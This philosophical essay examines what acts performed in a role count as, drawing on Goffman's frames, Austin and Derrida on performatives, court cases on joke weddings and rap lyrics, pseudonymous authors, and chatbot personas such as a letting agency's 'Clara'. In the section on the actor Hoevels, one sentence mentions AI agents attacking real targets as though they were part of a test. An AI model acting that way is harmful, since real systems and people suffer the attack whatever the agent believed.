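If two actors kissed on a station platform as they do on stage, passers-by would conclude that they were a couple. A theatre audience does not draw that conclusion. What an act counts as therefore depends partly on what the people around it think is happening. Goffman called such an understanding a frame, and made it the subject of *Frame Analysis* (1974).

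### Keyings and fabrications

Goffman starts with primary frameworks, which people use to make basic sense of an event. In a natural framework they see the event as purely physical and unguided, while in a social framework they see it as something that somebody did. *Review Symposium* (Davis and Gamson, 1975), a pair of reviews of Goffman's book, gives the example of a death that the police put down to a heart attack and a detective calls murder, so that only the detective has a reason to look for an agent.

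In what Goffman called a keying, people turn an activity that already makes sense into something modelled on it, and everyone taking part knows that they have done so. Rehearsals, plays and play-fights are all keyings. Goffman drew on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had watched monkeys play at fighting. Bateson thought that the monkeys must be able to signal that a nip, although it stood for a bite, did not mean what a bite would mean.

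In a fabrication, one or more people manage an activity so that somebody else forms a false belief about what is going on. Goffman calls a fabrication exploitative if it works against the interests of the person deceived, and benign if it doesn't. Practical jokes and psychology experiments are typically benign, while con games and espionage are exploitative. By this definition, an undercover officer's deception can be exploitative even if it serves the public good, as the police might say it does. The protesters who stood trial with HN298, the officer they knew as Michael Scott, surely had an interest in knowing that a policeman was listening to their legal advice.

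These transformations can be stacked, and Goffman calls the layers laminations. A film about an undercover officer is a keying of a fabrication, so its lead actor plays an officer who is pretending to be someone else.

Frames can also break. A keying may fail because somebody misreads it, as when a passer-by takes the filming of a bank robbery for a real one. A fabrication fails when the people it deceives find out, and this damages the reputation of those who kept it up much more. An actor recognised on stage can carry on with the scene, but the Special Demonstration Squad had to withdraw an officer whom a woman recognised at a meeting. Even in harmless settings, people are careful about stepping outside a frame. *Dr. Shelby, that's a world record!* (2022), a study of sixteen recorded two-person conversations in an experiment, found that participants felt a need to soften any breach of the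 experimental frame.

### Who is speaking?

Frames apply to whole activities. For a single utterance, *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981) divides the ordinary idea of a "speaker" into three parts. The *animator*, or "the talking machine", produces the sounds. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who has to stand by them. In everyday conversation, one person is usually all three. But at an international meeting, the animator may be an interpreter, the author an adviser, and the principal a minister.

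Goffman adds the *figure*, a character who belongs to the world that the words describe. Even the word "I" can introduce one. A man who recounts what he said thirty years ago is speaking about a figure with whom he may share little but a biography. Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman called Ann quotes her husband, Don. Ann is the animator of the quoted words and Don is their author, and in telling the story Ann holds him accountable for them. She also shows her own attitude towards what Don did by saying them. Actors similarly show an attitude towards a character when they make a villain ridiculous.

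Goffman's analysis was of talk. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend it to human action in general, which would cover signing a lease as well as speaking a line. The table below applies Goffman's terms to five kinds of performer. As before, "as presented" means that the performance makes someone appear to fill the place.

| Performer | Animator | Author | Principal | Figure |
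|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage actor playing Hamlet | The actor | Shakespeare | Nobody outside the play | Hamlet |
| Press officer | The press officer | The press officer, often with colleagues | The organisation | The organisation, or "we" |
| Undercover officer (HN298) | The officer | The officer, sometimes with his superiors | Michael Scott, as presented; otherwise it varies | Michael Scott |
| Con artist (the jeweller's customer) | The customer | The customer | Sir George, as presented; in fact the customer | Sir George, as the customer presented him |
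| Chatbot persona (Clara) | The deployed system | Disputed | The letting agency, for a repair order; otherwise unclear | Clara |

The undercover officer's principal varies because he spoke in more than one capacity. Goffman notes that a person can switch roles while still talking, as committee members do when they "change hats". HN298 really was the Young Liberals' membership secretary, so when he wrote to members about their subscriptions, he had to stand by what he wrote. If he told them how much he hated apartheid, they would have taken Michael Scott to be standing by it, but nobody would have been unless HN298 happened to agree.

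The author of Clara's emails is harder to identify. A playwright finishes a speech before an actor delivers it, but the system writes and delivers Clara's words together, one token at a time. The system chooses the words, at least in the sense that they come from its calculations and not from a script. But the agency decided what Clara would be like, and the developers shaped how the model writes. Goffman's author also chooses the sentiments, and whether the system can do that depends on whether it means to convey anything.

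Clara's principal can change in the middle of an email. The agency set up the system to handle repairs, so it is the obvious party to stand by an order for Tuesday. If the next line is that Clara always loved the garden at that house, it is hard to find anyone whose position this establishes.

### Sharing the frame

When everyone shares a frame, people can attribute the act to the character without misleading each other. If a theatregoer says that Hamlet killed Polonius, her friend understands her to mean "in the play". Goffman describes the words that characters in a modern Western play address to each other as "eternally sealed off from the audience", and the same is true of their sword thrusts. The actor is still the agent of whatever really happens on the stage, as Davidson would insist, but the frame provides a story in which Hamlet acts.

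If only the performer knows the frame, nobody else can add the unstated words "in the play" to a description of what the character does. When a customer pretended to be Sir George while buying a ring, the jeweller wrongly believed that Sir George himself was buying it. The customer is the agent because he and the jeweller shared no story in which the character could have bought the ring.

When only some people know that a role is being played, as with HN298's role as Michael Scott, what is being done depends on whether the people affected by the act share the frame. HN298's superiors could talk about what "Scott" had done much as theatregoers talk about Hamlet, but the magistrates who convicted him did not share that frame, and neither did the women whom other officers deceived into relationships.

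Improvised theatre complicates the first half of this argument because the performer is the author as well as the animator. Suppose an improviser playing an incompetent surgeon kills a patient and then, still in character, mocks a man in the front row for his weight. A shared frame attributes to the character only acts that stay inside the story. The killing is therefore the surgeon's act, but the insult is not, because a real person heard it and was its target. The improviser also thought of the insult, whereas an actor speaking a scripted one could at least point to the playwright.

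In hidden-camera comedy, the viewers and the target frame the same act differently. Suppose a comedian dressed as a traffic warden tells a driver that he is towing her car because it is the wrong colour. Viewers at home know he is performing and can laugh at the warden. The driver argues in earnest, and if she ends up in tears, the comedian has made her cry, and blaming the character would be a poor apology. When he points out the camera, she may start to laugh at the warden too, so that a benign fabrication becomes something more like a keying in her memory, but she was still upset for ten minutes.

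In live role-playing games, people act out characters for hours or days, often with no audience. If one character steals another's purse of toy coins, the victim can be furious with the thief and have tea with the thief's player afterwards. But if the thief's player takes the other player's phone and keeps it, the complaint is against the player. The frame also covers only the people who share it. A neighbour who sees masked people with replica guns may not know about the game, and then it is the players who have frightened him.

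Players who share a frame need not feel distant from their characters. Walter and Tsfati, in *Interactive Experience and Identification as Predictors of Attributing Responsibility in Video Games*, compared people who played the violent video game *Grand Theft Auto IV* with people who watched someone else play. Unlike the watchers, the players identified with the main character. Identifying with a criminal character may make "that was only my character" feel like a less complete answer, though it doesn't make the player a criminal.

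### Judging actors by their parts

Experiments suggest that audiences don't fully separate the actor from the character, even though they know that a television drama has a script. The "fundamental attribution error" is the tendency to explain what people do by their personalities and overlook their circumstances. Tal-Or and Papirman (2007), in *The fundamental attribution error in attributing fictional figures' characteristics to the actors*, looked for this error among viewers of television dramas. In the first of two studies, viewers tended to attribute an actor's behaviour on screen to the actor's own personality, although a script dictated it.

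The second study also found that viewers tended to judge the actor by the character. This tendency was related to how absorbed viewers said they were in the story. Showing them the same actor in two opposing roles did not weaken it, because they judged the actor by whichever scene they had seen last.

Tukachinsky (2019), in *Playing a bad character but endorsing a good cause*, found that the effect can carry over into another setting. Participants watched an actor play either a hero or a villain, and then watched him in an unrelated public service announcement. Those who had seen him as a villain rated his personality less positively, felt less of a bond with him, and listed more negative thoughts about the announcement.

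These results are about traits, and a viewer can think an actor seems cruel without believing that he committed the villain's crimes. It can be reasonable to infer something about an actor from his parts, since directors may cast people who seem the type, but casting can't easily explain why the last scene mattered so much when viewers had seen the same actor in opposite roles. They were probably forming a quick impression and failing to correct it. A shared frame seems to settle what people say was done, but they can still draw unsound conclusions about the actor.

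Chatbots may encourage a related mistake, that of crediting another with a social role that requires abilities the other doesn't have. Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, partly as an "antidote to anthropomorphism", but Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025) that playing along with the role allows the mistake to arise. Their human example is a popular entomology teacher who takes over a course on the history of music. He plays the clarinet and sounds confident, and his students treat him as an expert on a subject he barely knows.

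A person who confides in a chatbot playing a therapist can make this mistake even while knowing it is a chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues argue from theory and examples, not from an experiment, but the studies of television viewers make their claim more believable. If they are right, labelling Clara as an AI only partly establishes a shared frame. The tenant would know that an AI was writing to her, but might still credit it with a letting agent's competence.

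### When everyone is wrong about the facts

Everyone present can share a frame and still be mistaken about what is happening. In 2008 the actor Daniel Hoevels was playing Mortimer in Friedrich Schiller's *Mary Stuart* at the Burgtheater in Vienna. In Mortimer's suicide scene, Hoevels put a knife to his throat and blood poured from his neck. The audience applauded. According to Time, he staggered off the stage and collapsed, with a cut through skin and fat that had missed the main artery.

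The knife was a replacement for a damaged prop and still had its price tag on. Playbill's *Actor Hoevels Injured With Knife During Vienna Production of Mary Stuart* reports the theatre company's explanation that somebody had "carelessly" ignored instructions to blunt it. The police looked into negligence by the props staff, not attempted murder. Hoevels played Mortimer again the next night with a bandage round his neck.

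Mortimer kills himself in the play. Hoevels, who played him, meant to portray the suicide with a harmless prop but accidentally cut his own throat. The people who applauded understood that he was trying to portray a suicide, but they thought the blood was a special effect and didn't realize he had actually cut himself.

Goffman recognised this limit. In a note that Davis and Gamson quote, he writes that it is not enough to study what people make of an event, and that one must also ask how it affects social life in ways they don't appreciate. A frame determines what people take to be going on, and so how they respond, but it doesn't stop a sharp blade from cutting. The same limit applied when AI agents attacked real targets as though these were part of a test.

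On 21 October 2021, on the New Mexico set of the western *Rust*, the actor Alec Baldwin was preparing for a scene when his revolver fired a live round, killing the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounding the director, Joel Souza. The first assistant director, David Halls, had mistakenly announced a "cold gun", meaning one that was safe to handle. Baldwin said he had drawn back the hammer and let it go without pulling the trigger, but prosecutors maintained that he must have pulled it.

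On Davidson's account, this dispute makes little difference to whose act the shooting was. If Baldwin pulled the trigger, he shot Hutchins without intending to. If the gun fired because he released the hammer, the shot still resulted from something he did on purpose, so the same description fits. Baldwin's character, an outlaw, doesn't help explain the shooting, because the crew was not filming and nobody in the story shoots a cinematographer.

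Halls pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon and received six months' unsupervised probation. In March 2024 a jury convicted Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, the film's armourer, of involuntary manslaughter, and the judge later sentenced her to eighteen months in prison. Baldwin went on trial for the same offence that July. Within days the judge permanently dismissed the case because the state had withheld evidence about ammunition from his lawyers, so no jury decided whether he was guilty. Neither Halls nor Gutierrez-Reed was playing a character, and their jobs included making sure that what everyone on the set believed about the guns was true.

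## Promises, assertions and vows spoken in a role

Whether someone has made a promise depends largely on what the people present take his words to be, whereas a sharp knife cuts an actor's throat even if everyone in the theatre believes it is blunt. If an actor playing a merchant promises another character a hundred ducats, nobody can collect them from the actor afterwards. But if HN298, the officer undercover as Michael Scott, told his fellow defendants that he would be at their next meeting, they could reasonably count on him to be there.

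### Hollow or void

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, called an utterance "performative" if saying it performs an action rather than reporting one. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing one. People can also use performatives to name a ship or leave a watch to a brother.

For Austin, saying the words performs an act such as promising or naming only if there is an accepted procedure, it applies to these people in these circumstances, and they carry it out correctly and completely. Otherwise the act misfires, which means that it doesn't happen. A man who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*" has not named it if somebody else was chosen to do so. Austin adds that the speaker should have the intentions that the procedure requires and act on them later. A speaker who doesn't has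 abused the procedure, but the act still happens, so a man who promises without meaning to keep his word has still made a promise.

In Euripides' *Hippolytus*, the hero says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin thought that accepting this excuse would also give a bigamist an excuse for his "I do". He agreed that a speaker must say the words "seriously", but he denied that this requires a separate inner act of promising.

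Austin says only that a performative is "in a peculiar way hollow or void" when an actor says it on stage. Elsewhere in the lectures he uses "hollow" for abuses, where the act happens, and "void" for misfires, where it doesn't, so the phrase leaves it unclear whether an actor's promise is made at all. He doesn't pursue the matter, because he sets plays, poems and soliloquies aside as "parasitic" on the normal use of language. *Etiolations* (Friggieri, 2014) quotes a related paper in which Austin puts jokes in the same group.

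### The actress and the bride

Jacques Derrida objected to this exclusion in *Signature Event Context* (1972). A bride's vow works only because the people present recognise it as a formula for getting married. The formula must therefore be repeatable, which means an actor can also repeat it on stage. Derrida denied that this possibility is an accident external to language, since a vow that nobody could repeat on stage would not work in church either. He concluded that a speaker's intention helps explain what an utterance does but cannot fully determine it.

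Searle replied to Derrida in "Reiterating the Differences" (1977). According to the summary printed with *Signature Event Context* in the book *Limited Inc*, he thought that Derrida had mistaken a research strategy for a metaphysical claim. The strategy was to start with standard cases of promising rather than promises made by actors. Calling stage promises "parasitic" meant only that they depend logically on ordinary ones, not that anything is wrong with them. Searle also denied that repeatability counts against intention, arguing that speakers can express new intentions only because they and their hearers know rules that apply repeatedly.

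Derrida and Searle disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Derrida grants that repetition in a wedding differs in kind from repetition in a play, and Searle grants that words must be repeatable. Derrida's point does show that we cannot tell from the words which vow is real. An actress and a bride may say the same thing in the same dress, so if only one of them gets married, the difference must lie in the circumstances.

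David Saltz rejects Searle's view that actors only pretend to perform speech acts. He argues in "How to Do Things on Stage" (1991) that they perform some real ones, and he criticizes Searle's claim again in the last chapter of *The Reality of the Theater Event*. If an actor playing a king tells a servant to bring wine, the actor playing the servant has to bring it, and if he misses his cue, the king may repeat the order more sharply. The line then works as a real request from one actor to another, even if the wine is grape juice. Similarly, a bridge player who bids four spades really bids, but her bid commits her to nothing after the game. So Saltz may be right about requests on stage, but an actor playing a merchant who promises to pay a hundred ducats would still not owe anyone the money.

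### What a commitment needs

A speaker needs standing to commit himself, meaning he must be in a position to take on the commitment. Someone must also hear the words and understand them as a promise. Finally, the people involved must share an understanding that such words, said here and now, count as a commitment.

Suppose the actor playing the merchant steps forward at the curtain call, still in costume, and promises the front row their money back because the lights failed. They hear a promise, and everyone understands that the play is over. But he probably lacks the standing to make it, since the theatre's manager decides on refunds. During the play, he had the standing to give away his own money, and several hundred people heard him say the words of a promise, but they did not take the words to count outside the story.

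An actor cannot always get an audience to take his words as an assertion by insisting that he means them. In a later essay, Davidson imagined an actor in a scene about a fire who shouts "Fire!" and adds, as the script requires, that he means it. Then a real fire breaks out, and he shouts the same words to warn the audience. This time he is trying to make an assertion, but the audience has no reason to take it as one.

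An undercover officer, by contrast, can make a real promise in a role. Suppose HN298, undercover as Michael Scott, promised to bring the press photographs to the defendants' next meeting. He was able to bring them, and he knew that the others had heard him and taken his words as a promise, so the conditions for a promise were met. If he privately planned to lose the photographs, his promise was insincere rather than pretended, and his excuse would be the same as Hippolytus's. The promise was also his own, because Michael Scott was not a separate person who could bring the photographs instead.

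His assertions were just as real. If he said that his name was Michael Scott, he was not pretending to assert something but lying.

A cover identity matters more when a commitment requires special standing. Austin mentions a man who commits bigamy by going through a second wedding, but does not thereby marry twice. A married officer who went through a wedding under his cover name would be in the same position, even if his character was single.

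### Weddings and a farm

Courts have had to decide when words spoken as a joke are not legally binding. *McClurg v. Terry* (1870), decided by the New Jersey Court of Chancery, concerned a wedding the previous November. A nineteen-year-old woman had returned from an excursion with friends. According to LexPlug's *McClurg v. Terry*, a study guide to the case, she jokingly challenged one of them to marry her on the spot. He accepted, a justice of the peace in the group performed the ceremony, and both made the proper responses. She later asked the court to declare the marriage void.

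The New Jersey Court of Chancery held that a wedding ceremony is not a marriage if both parties understood it as a joke at the time and have treated it as one since. It reached this decision even though the justice had real authority and the couple said the right words. The wedding was much like improvised theatre in which everyone present knew they were watching or giving a performance.

In *Girvan v. Griffin*, a later New Jersey case, the petitioner also said a wedding had been a joke, but the clergyman and a witness had not thought it was one. Nothing else supported the petitioner's story, and the appeal failed. In *Petition for Annulment*, another New Jersey court filing, a man who said he had married "as a vacation frolic" cited the sort of facts that might help: he took the woman back to her boarding house that evening, slept at his own hotel, and never presented her as his wife.

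A joke is a harder case when only one side knows about it. *Lucy v. Zehmer*, decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia in 1954, arose from a conversation in a restaurant in December 1952. W. O. Lucy bet the restaurant's owner, A. H. Zehmer, that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. They drank and argued about whether Lucy had the money. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he agreed to sell. Lucy wanted Zehmer's wife to sign as well, so Zehmer tore up the first version and wrote another with "We" in place of "I". Lucy put the signed paper in his pocket and offered five dollars to seal the bargain.

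Zehmer testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and was only trying to make Lucy admit that he did not have $50,000. When his wife at first refused to sign, he whispered to her that it was a joke. Zehmer was in effect claiming that he had played a man who wanted to sell his farm, and that his wife knew this but Lucy did not.

The court didn't believe him, because the two men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes and the agreement provided for a check on the title to the land. But the court also held that a secret joke would have made no difference, because the law attributes to a person an intention that matches "the reasonable meaning of his words and acts". This test is objective and depends on what a reasonable person in Lucy's place would have taken Zehmer to mean. The rule has an exception if the other party knows about the hidden meaning, so Lucy would have had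 a much weaker case if he had overheard the whisper. He hadn't, and the court ordered the Zehmers to go through with the sale.

The objective test for contracts would also have released the couple in New Jersey, since each knew that the other was joking. Their release therefore did not depend on a difference between marriage and contract, and the court described intention as necessary to marriage "as in every other contract". Marriage and contract differ on this point only when one person is serious and the other is not.

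In 2024, an Australian court annulled the marriage of a woman who had believed the wedding was a social-media prank. Under Australian law, a marriage is void if either party was mistaken about the nature of the ceremony. If the groom knew what she believed, the test in *Lucy* would not have bound her either. But if he had reasonably thought she was serious, that test would have bound her to a contract to sell him a farm, while the marriage would still have been void.

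This is probably because the stakes differ. Lucy had brought in his brother for half the price and hired a lawyer to examine the title, and nobody could safely rely on a signed agreement if a private joke could undo it. A court can transfer a farm without asking much more of the seller, but it is harder to hold a woman to a shared life she never agreed to, and the groom's disappointment is a poor reason to do so. Appearances still matter in marriage cases, though. Couples who regret a real wedding have a motive to say it was a joke, which may be why the New Jersey courts wanted more than the petitioner's word.

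### When a chatbot promises

Suppose Clara, a letting agency's chatbot, tells a tenant, "I promise a plumber will come on Tuesday," and the tenant takes the day off work. It isn't obvious that anyone has made the tenant a promise.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that what current chatbots produce is literally meaningless. On the leading theories, words get their meaning from a speaker who intends to communicate, follows conventions that he could have broken, or has the right causal connection to the things he talks about. Mallory accepts for the sake of his argument that chatbots meet none of these conditions. In his view, the people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in Walton's sense, with the text as a prop, and are not deluded.

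Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that played a therapist called DOCTOR by turning people's remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum thought people like her were becoming deluded. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. On his account, it was true in the game that DOCTOR asked her questions, and DOCTOR was a character distinct from the software. Siri, likewise, has stayed the same character while engineers changed its software.

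Mallory thinks that such games can teach us about the real world. We learn a sum by treating a pocket calculator as though it answered questions. Similarly, the tenant might learn from Clara's message that a plumber is coming, provided the system reliably sends such messages only after booking one. But a tenant who uses Clara as an instrument in this way has not been given a promise. If no plumber comes, the tenant has only had a false reading, whereas a promise would have given the tenant a complaint against whoever made it.

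Mallory doesn't discuss promises, but his view suggests that Clara promises only in the game, as the merchant promises only in the play. The comparison fails because nobody expects to receive the merchant's ducats, whereas the agency set Clara up so that tenants would act on her messages about repairs. Mallory also accepts that some people are not playing at all. A plumber who believes that a woman called Clara has ordered a repair is mistaken about who wrote to him.

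Even if Clara's words mean nothing coming from her, somebody else can use them to make a commitment. Mallory discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, in which a man finds writing on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter. He has still asked for a quarter even if spilled ink made the marks by accident. Austin likewise noted that one can place a bet by putting a coin in a machine. The machine intends nothing, but whoever runs the betting still has to pay the winners. The letting agency uses Clara's messages in much the same way, so her promise of a plumber commits the agency. Courts have begun to treat chatbots similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court, in line with a Canadian ruling of 2024, refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party.

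In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) ask whether an AI system could make assertions of its own. They regard assertion as a social practice with norms. To take part, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. On their view, a base model's outputs lack that function. Post-training for accuracy may supply it, but people still cannot sanction the resulting model.

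A dying man can assert something even though nobody will have time to hold it against him, so presumably a speaker need only be the sort of being whom others can hold to account. Clara is not obviously that sort of being. If tenants stop trusting her, the agency can change one line of the system prompt and call the same system Nina. HN298 could drop the name Michael Scott too, but he would still be the man who had broken his promise. Developers could retrain the model behind Clara, but changing what it does next is not enough to make that a punishment, since recalibrating a thermometer does the same. A system with a lasting reputation, and something to lose if that reputation suffered, might be a better candidate for being held to account.

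Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertions, which people make through AI systems. When a collection agency's AI system sends a man an email signed "Dana" saying he owes £300, the agency can be asserting this by proxy, as a company does through a press officer. If he owes nothing, the agency has told him something false, even though nobody there wrote the sentence.

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes a compromise in which chatbots are "proto-assertors" whose statements fall somewhat short of full assertion. That may describe the system fairly, but a similar idea of half-promises would not help the tenant much. Parents can treat a small child's promise to tidy her room as half a promise, but the tenant has to decide whether to take Tuesday off, so she needs to know whether anyone owes her a plumber.

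Not everything a persona promises commits the company behind it. If a tenant coaxes Clara into promising him a flat for £1 a month, he can't reasonably think the agency means it. He is in the same position as Lucy would be if she had overheard the whisper. If someone asks a chatbot to play a pirate, and the pirate swears to share his treasure, the promise is effectively one made on stage. It is harder to say what a company owes if it sells companionship and its persona promises a lonely customer never to leave. The customer has paid for words of that kind, and only the company can keep the promise, by leaving the persona running.

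## Authors who disown what their pseudonyms say

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855) published several of his best-known books under the names of invented people, such as Johannes de silentio and Victor Eremita. In 1846 he admitted that he had written them, but denied that the opinions in them were his.

### Kierkegaard's explanation

Kierkegaard made the admission in "A First and Last Explanation", a few unnumbered pages at the end of the *Concluding Unscientific Postscript*, whose title page names Johannes Climacus as its author. Pseudonyms were common in Copenhagen. Stewart (2012), in *Søren Kierkegaard and the Problem of Pseudonymity*, explains that they spared writers personal quarrels in a small town and sometimes protected them from the censorship laws. Even critics who knew who had written a piece had to respond as if the pseudonym were its author.

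Kierkegaard compared himself to a prompter, who feeds actors their lines. He said he had invented the authors, who had then produced the books. "Thus in the pseudonymous books there is not a single word by me," he wrote, in the translation Stewart quotes. He claimed to have no opinion about the books except as an outsider, and no knowledge of their meaning except as a reader. He asked anyone who quoted the books to cite the pseudonym instead of him.

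Kierkegaard gives his reason in the same text, which Alastair Hannay has translated as *A first and last declaration by S. Kierkegaard* (2010). His characters had to be free to despair, be arrogant and ignore good and evil as far as their psychology would take them, which no real person would dare to do within the bounds of moral conduct. *Either/Or*, for example, includes the diary of a man who plans the seduction of a young woman and then abandons her. Kierkegaard could write the diary without recommending what the man did.

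Kierkegaard wrote that he still had legal and literary responsibility for the books, because he had brought them into the real world, which cannot deal with invented authors. He also said that the printer and the censor had always known officially who the author was. *The Labyrinthine Authorship*, the University of Copenhagen's list of his works, attributes *Philosophical Fragments* and the *Postscript* to Johannes Climacus, "edited by S. Kierkegaard". He explained that he put his name on the *Fragments* because its subject was so important that a real, named person ought to answer for the book.

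Stewart doubts that the pseudonyms were as independent as Kierkegaard suggested. Kierkegaard wrote *The Concept of Anxiety* to publish under his own name, but just before it went to the printer, he cut his name off the title page and added "Vigilius Haufniensis", the watchman of Copenhagen. He left in a dedication to a dead mentor and a mention of lectures he had attended in Berlin. Several of the pseudonyms also complain that Hegel's system has no ethics, and Kierkegaard makes the same complaint in his journals. A reader who attributes it to Kierkegaard is surely right, even though he asked readers not to, because an author's disavowal is evidence about what he believes but can still be false.

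### Pessoa's other poets

The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa (1888–1935) called his invented authors *heteronyms*. A heteronym is supposed to be a different writer, with his own temperament, style and opinions, whereas a pen name such as George Eliot is another name for the person writing, Mary Anne Evans. Pessoa's three main heteronyms were Alberto Caeiro, who writes plain verse about looking at things without thinking about them; Ricardo Reis, a doctor who writes polished classical odes; and Álvaro de Campos, a naval engineer who writes long, noisy poems about machines.

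In a letter to a younger critic, *Letter to Adolfo Casais Monteiro, 13 January 1935*, Pessoa described how he came to invent the poets he wrote as. He had tried for several days to invent a poet of country life as a joke on a friend, and had given up. Then, on 8 March 1914, he stood at a chest of drawers and wrote more than thirty poems in "a kind of ecstasy". He felt that someone had appeared in him, and he at once named this poet Alberto Caeiro and thought of him as his master. He then looked for disciples for Caeiro, and found Reis and Campos. He worked out who had influenced whom and listened to their arguments in his head. Although he had created them all, it seemed to him that he "was the one who was least there".

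The full Portuguese text, *Carta a Adolfo Casais Monteiro* (1935), contains birth dates and physical descriptions for all three of Pessoa's poets. Pessoa also writes that Caeiro wrote Portuguese badly and that Reis wrote it better than Pessoa himself did, but with a purism Pessoa found excessive. Pessoa gave his poets writing habits he disagreed with, which is a stronger separation than Kierkegaard managed with Vigilius Haufniensis.

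Yet in the same letter Pessoa says that he himself writes in Caeiro's name by unexpected inspiration, in Reis's after abstract deliberation, and in Campos's from a sudden impulse to write. So even on his own account, one man did the writing in three different states of mind. His feeling of absence on that day in 1914 doesn't show that anyone else wrote the poems. The letter may not be wholly reliable either. Zenith, who translated it, notes that Pessoa misdated his first sketches of Reis's kind of poem by about two years, and that it is debatable how "other" Reis and Campos really were.

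Campos also intruded on Pessoa's private life. The *Letter from Álvaro de Campos to Ofélia Queiroz* (1929) was sent to a real woman whom Pessoa was courting, and she received it. In it, Campos says that Pessoa is in no state to communicate anything, "even to a split pea", and forbids her to lose weight, sleep badly or think about Pessoa. As Pessoa's sincere friend, he advises her to throw her mental image of Pessoa down the drain. If the advice had hurt her, she could have complained to Pessoa, and saying that Campos had sent the letter would have been a poor excuse.

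### Holding a claim and publishing it

These cases require a distinction between holding a claim and publishing it. An author holds a claim if they believe it and are ready to stand by it, and publishes it by putting it before other people, whether or not they hold it.

An author can attribute a view to a character. In the story of *Either/Or*, a judge called William believes that marriage is better than a series of love affairs. Kierkegaard could write William's letters without agreeing with them, and perhaps nobody outside the story holds William's view.

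Kierkegaard could not make William the publisher of *Either/Or*, because publishing happens outside the story. The book includes a story about its own publication, in which Victor Eremita claims to have come across other people's papers and decided to print them. Eremita published the book in that story, but Kierkegaard published the copies that went on sale in Copenhagen in February 1843.

Defamation law supports this. In English and American law, a newspaper that prints somebody else's libel has generally published a libel itself, even if it names the source and doesn't believe the claim. There are exceptions, such as fair reports of court proceedings. But if a publisher can be liable for another real person's claim, it is hard to see how an author could avoid liability by attributing the claim to an invented person.

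None of this makes an author guilty of what his villains say. Kierkegaard presented "The Seducer's Diary" as the diary of a seducer. He is responsible only for publishing those words in that form, which did little obvious harm.

### Lyrics as evidence

The difference matters more when someone could go to prison. Prosecutors in the United States have often offered a defendant's rap lyrics as evidence that he committed a crime, or that he is the sort of person who would. They usually treat the claims of the character in the song as the performer's own.

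At Vonte Skinner's trial for attempted murder, the prosecution read out thirteen pages of violent lyrics from his notebooks. He had written many of them in the voice of a figure called "Threat", and some of them years before the shooting. The jury convicted him. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Jersey observed that nobody presumes Bob Marley shot a sheriff because he wrote "I Shot the Sheriff". It ruled that the jury should not have heard Skinner's lyrics, because they lacked a strong connection to the details of the crime.

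Prosecutors could point out that Skinner had "Threat" tattooed on his arm. The tattoo suggests the character mattered to him, but people get tattoos of many things they would like to be, and it isn't evidence of who fired a gun in 2005.

A song can still contain facts, and if its character knows a detail of a killing that only the killer would know, the performer must have learned it somehow. In *Montague v. State* (2020), Maryland's highest court allowed a jury to hear a verse that a murder defendant had recorded over a jail telephone and that later appeared on Instagram. The court found that the verse matched details of the killing, and also considered its threats against "snitches", which might have been meant to frighten witnesses.

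California has put a similar approach into law. Since January 2023, its judges have had to give creative work little weight as a literal account unless the defendant made it close to the time of the crime, it closely resembles the crime, or it includes details that were not public. They must also consider whether it will encourage racial bias or lead jurors to think that the defendant is violent by nature. Louisiana also passed restrictions in 2023, but judges in most states still decide case by case under the general rules of evidence.

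The worry about bias has some experimental support. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016) showed people the same violent lyrics, labeled as either rap or country. Those who thought they were reading rap found the lyrics more offensive and were more inclined to take them literally. This suggests that audiences accept some performers as speaking in character more readily than others, though the participants were not jurors hearing a whole trial.

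Sometimes publishing the words is the alleged crime. Anthony Elonis, a Pennsylvania man whose wife had left him, posted violent verses about her on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie. He added disclaimers that they were fictitious and compared them to Eminem's songs. His wife was frightened, and a jury convicted him of making threats. In 2015 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury had been told to consider only how a reasonable person would understand the posts, when Elonis's own state of mind mattered too. An appeal court then upheld the conviction because it was sure he had known how people would take his words. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a speaker can be guilty if he consciously disregards a substantial risk that people will take his words as threats.

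Elonis posted the verses, even though he used the pseudonym Tone Dougie. The name and the disclaimers were relevant only as evidence of what he expected his wife to think when she read them.

### The Alex Jones argument

In April 2017 the American broadcaster Alex Jones, who spreads conspiracy theories on his Infowars show, was in a custody dispute with his former wife in Austin, Texas. His lawyer, Randall Wilhite, told the judge at a hearing that Jones was a performance artist "playing a character". Wilhite argued that judging Jones as a father by his broadcasts would be like judging Jack Nicholson by his performance as the Joker.

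This argument makes some sense in a custody case, because what sort of father a man is depends on how he behaves at home, and a ranting broadcaster might be patient there. Skinner's lawyers made the same objection to the notebooks. But Nicholson's audience knew he was acting, whereas Jones said in public that, satire aside, he believed what he told his viewers. The jury gave his former wife the right to decide where their three children would mainly live. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show what the jurors made of the character.

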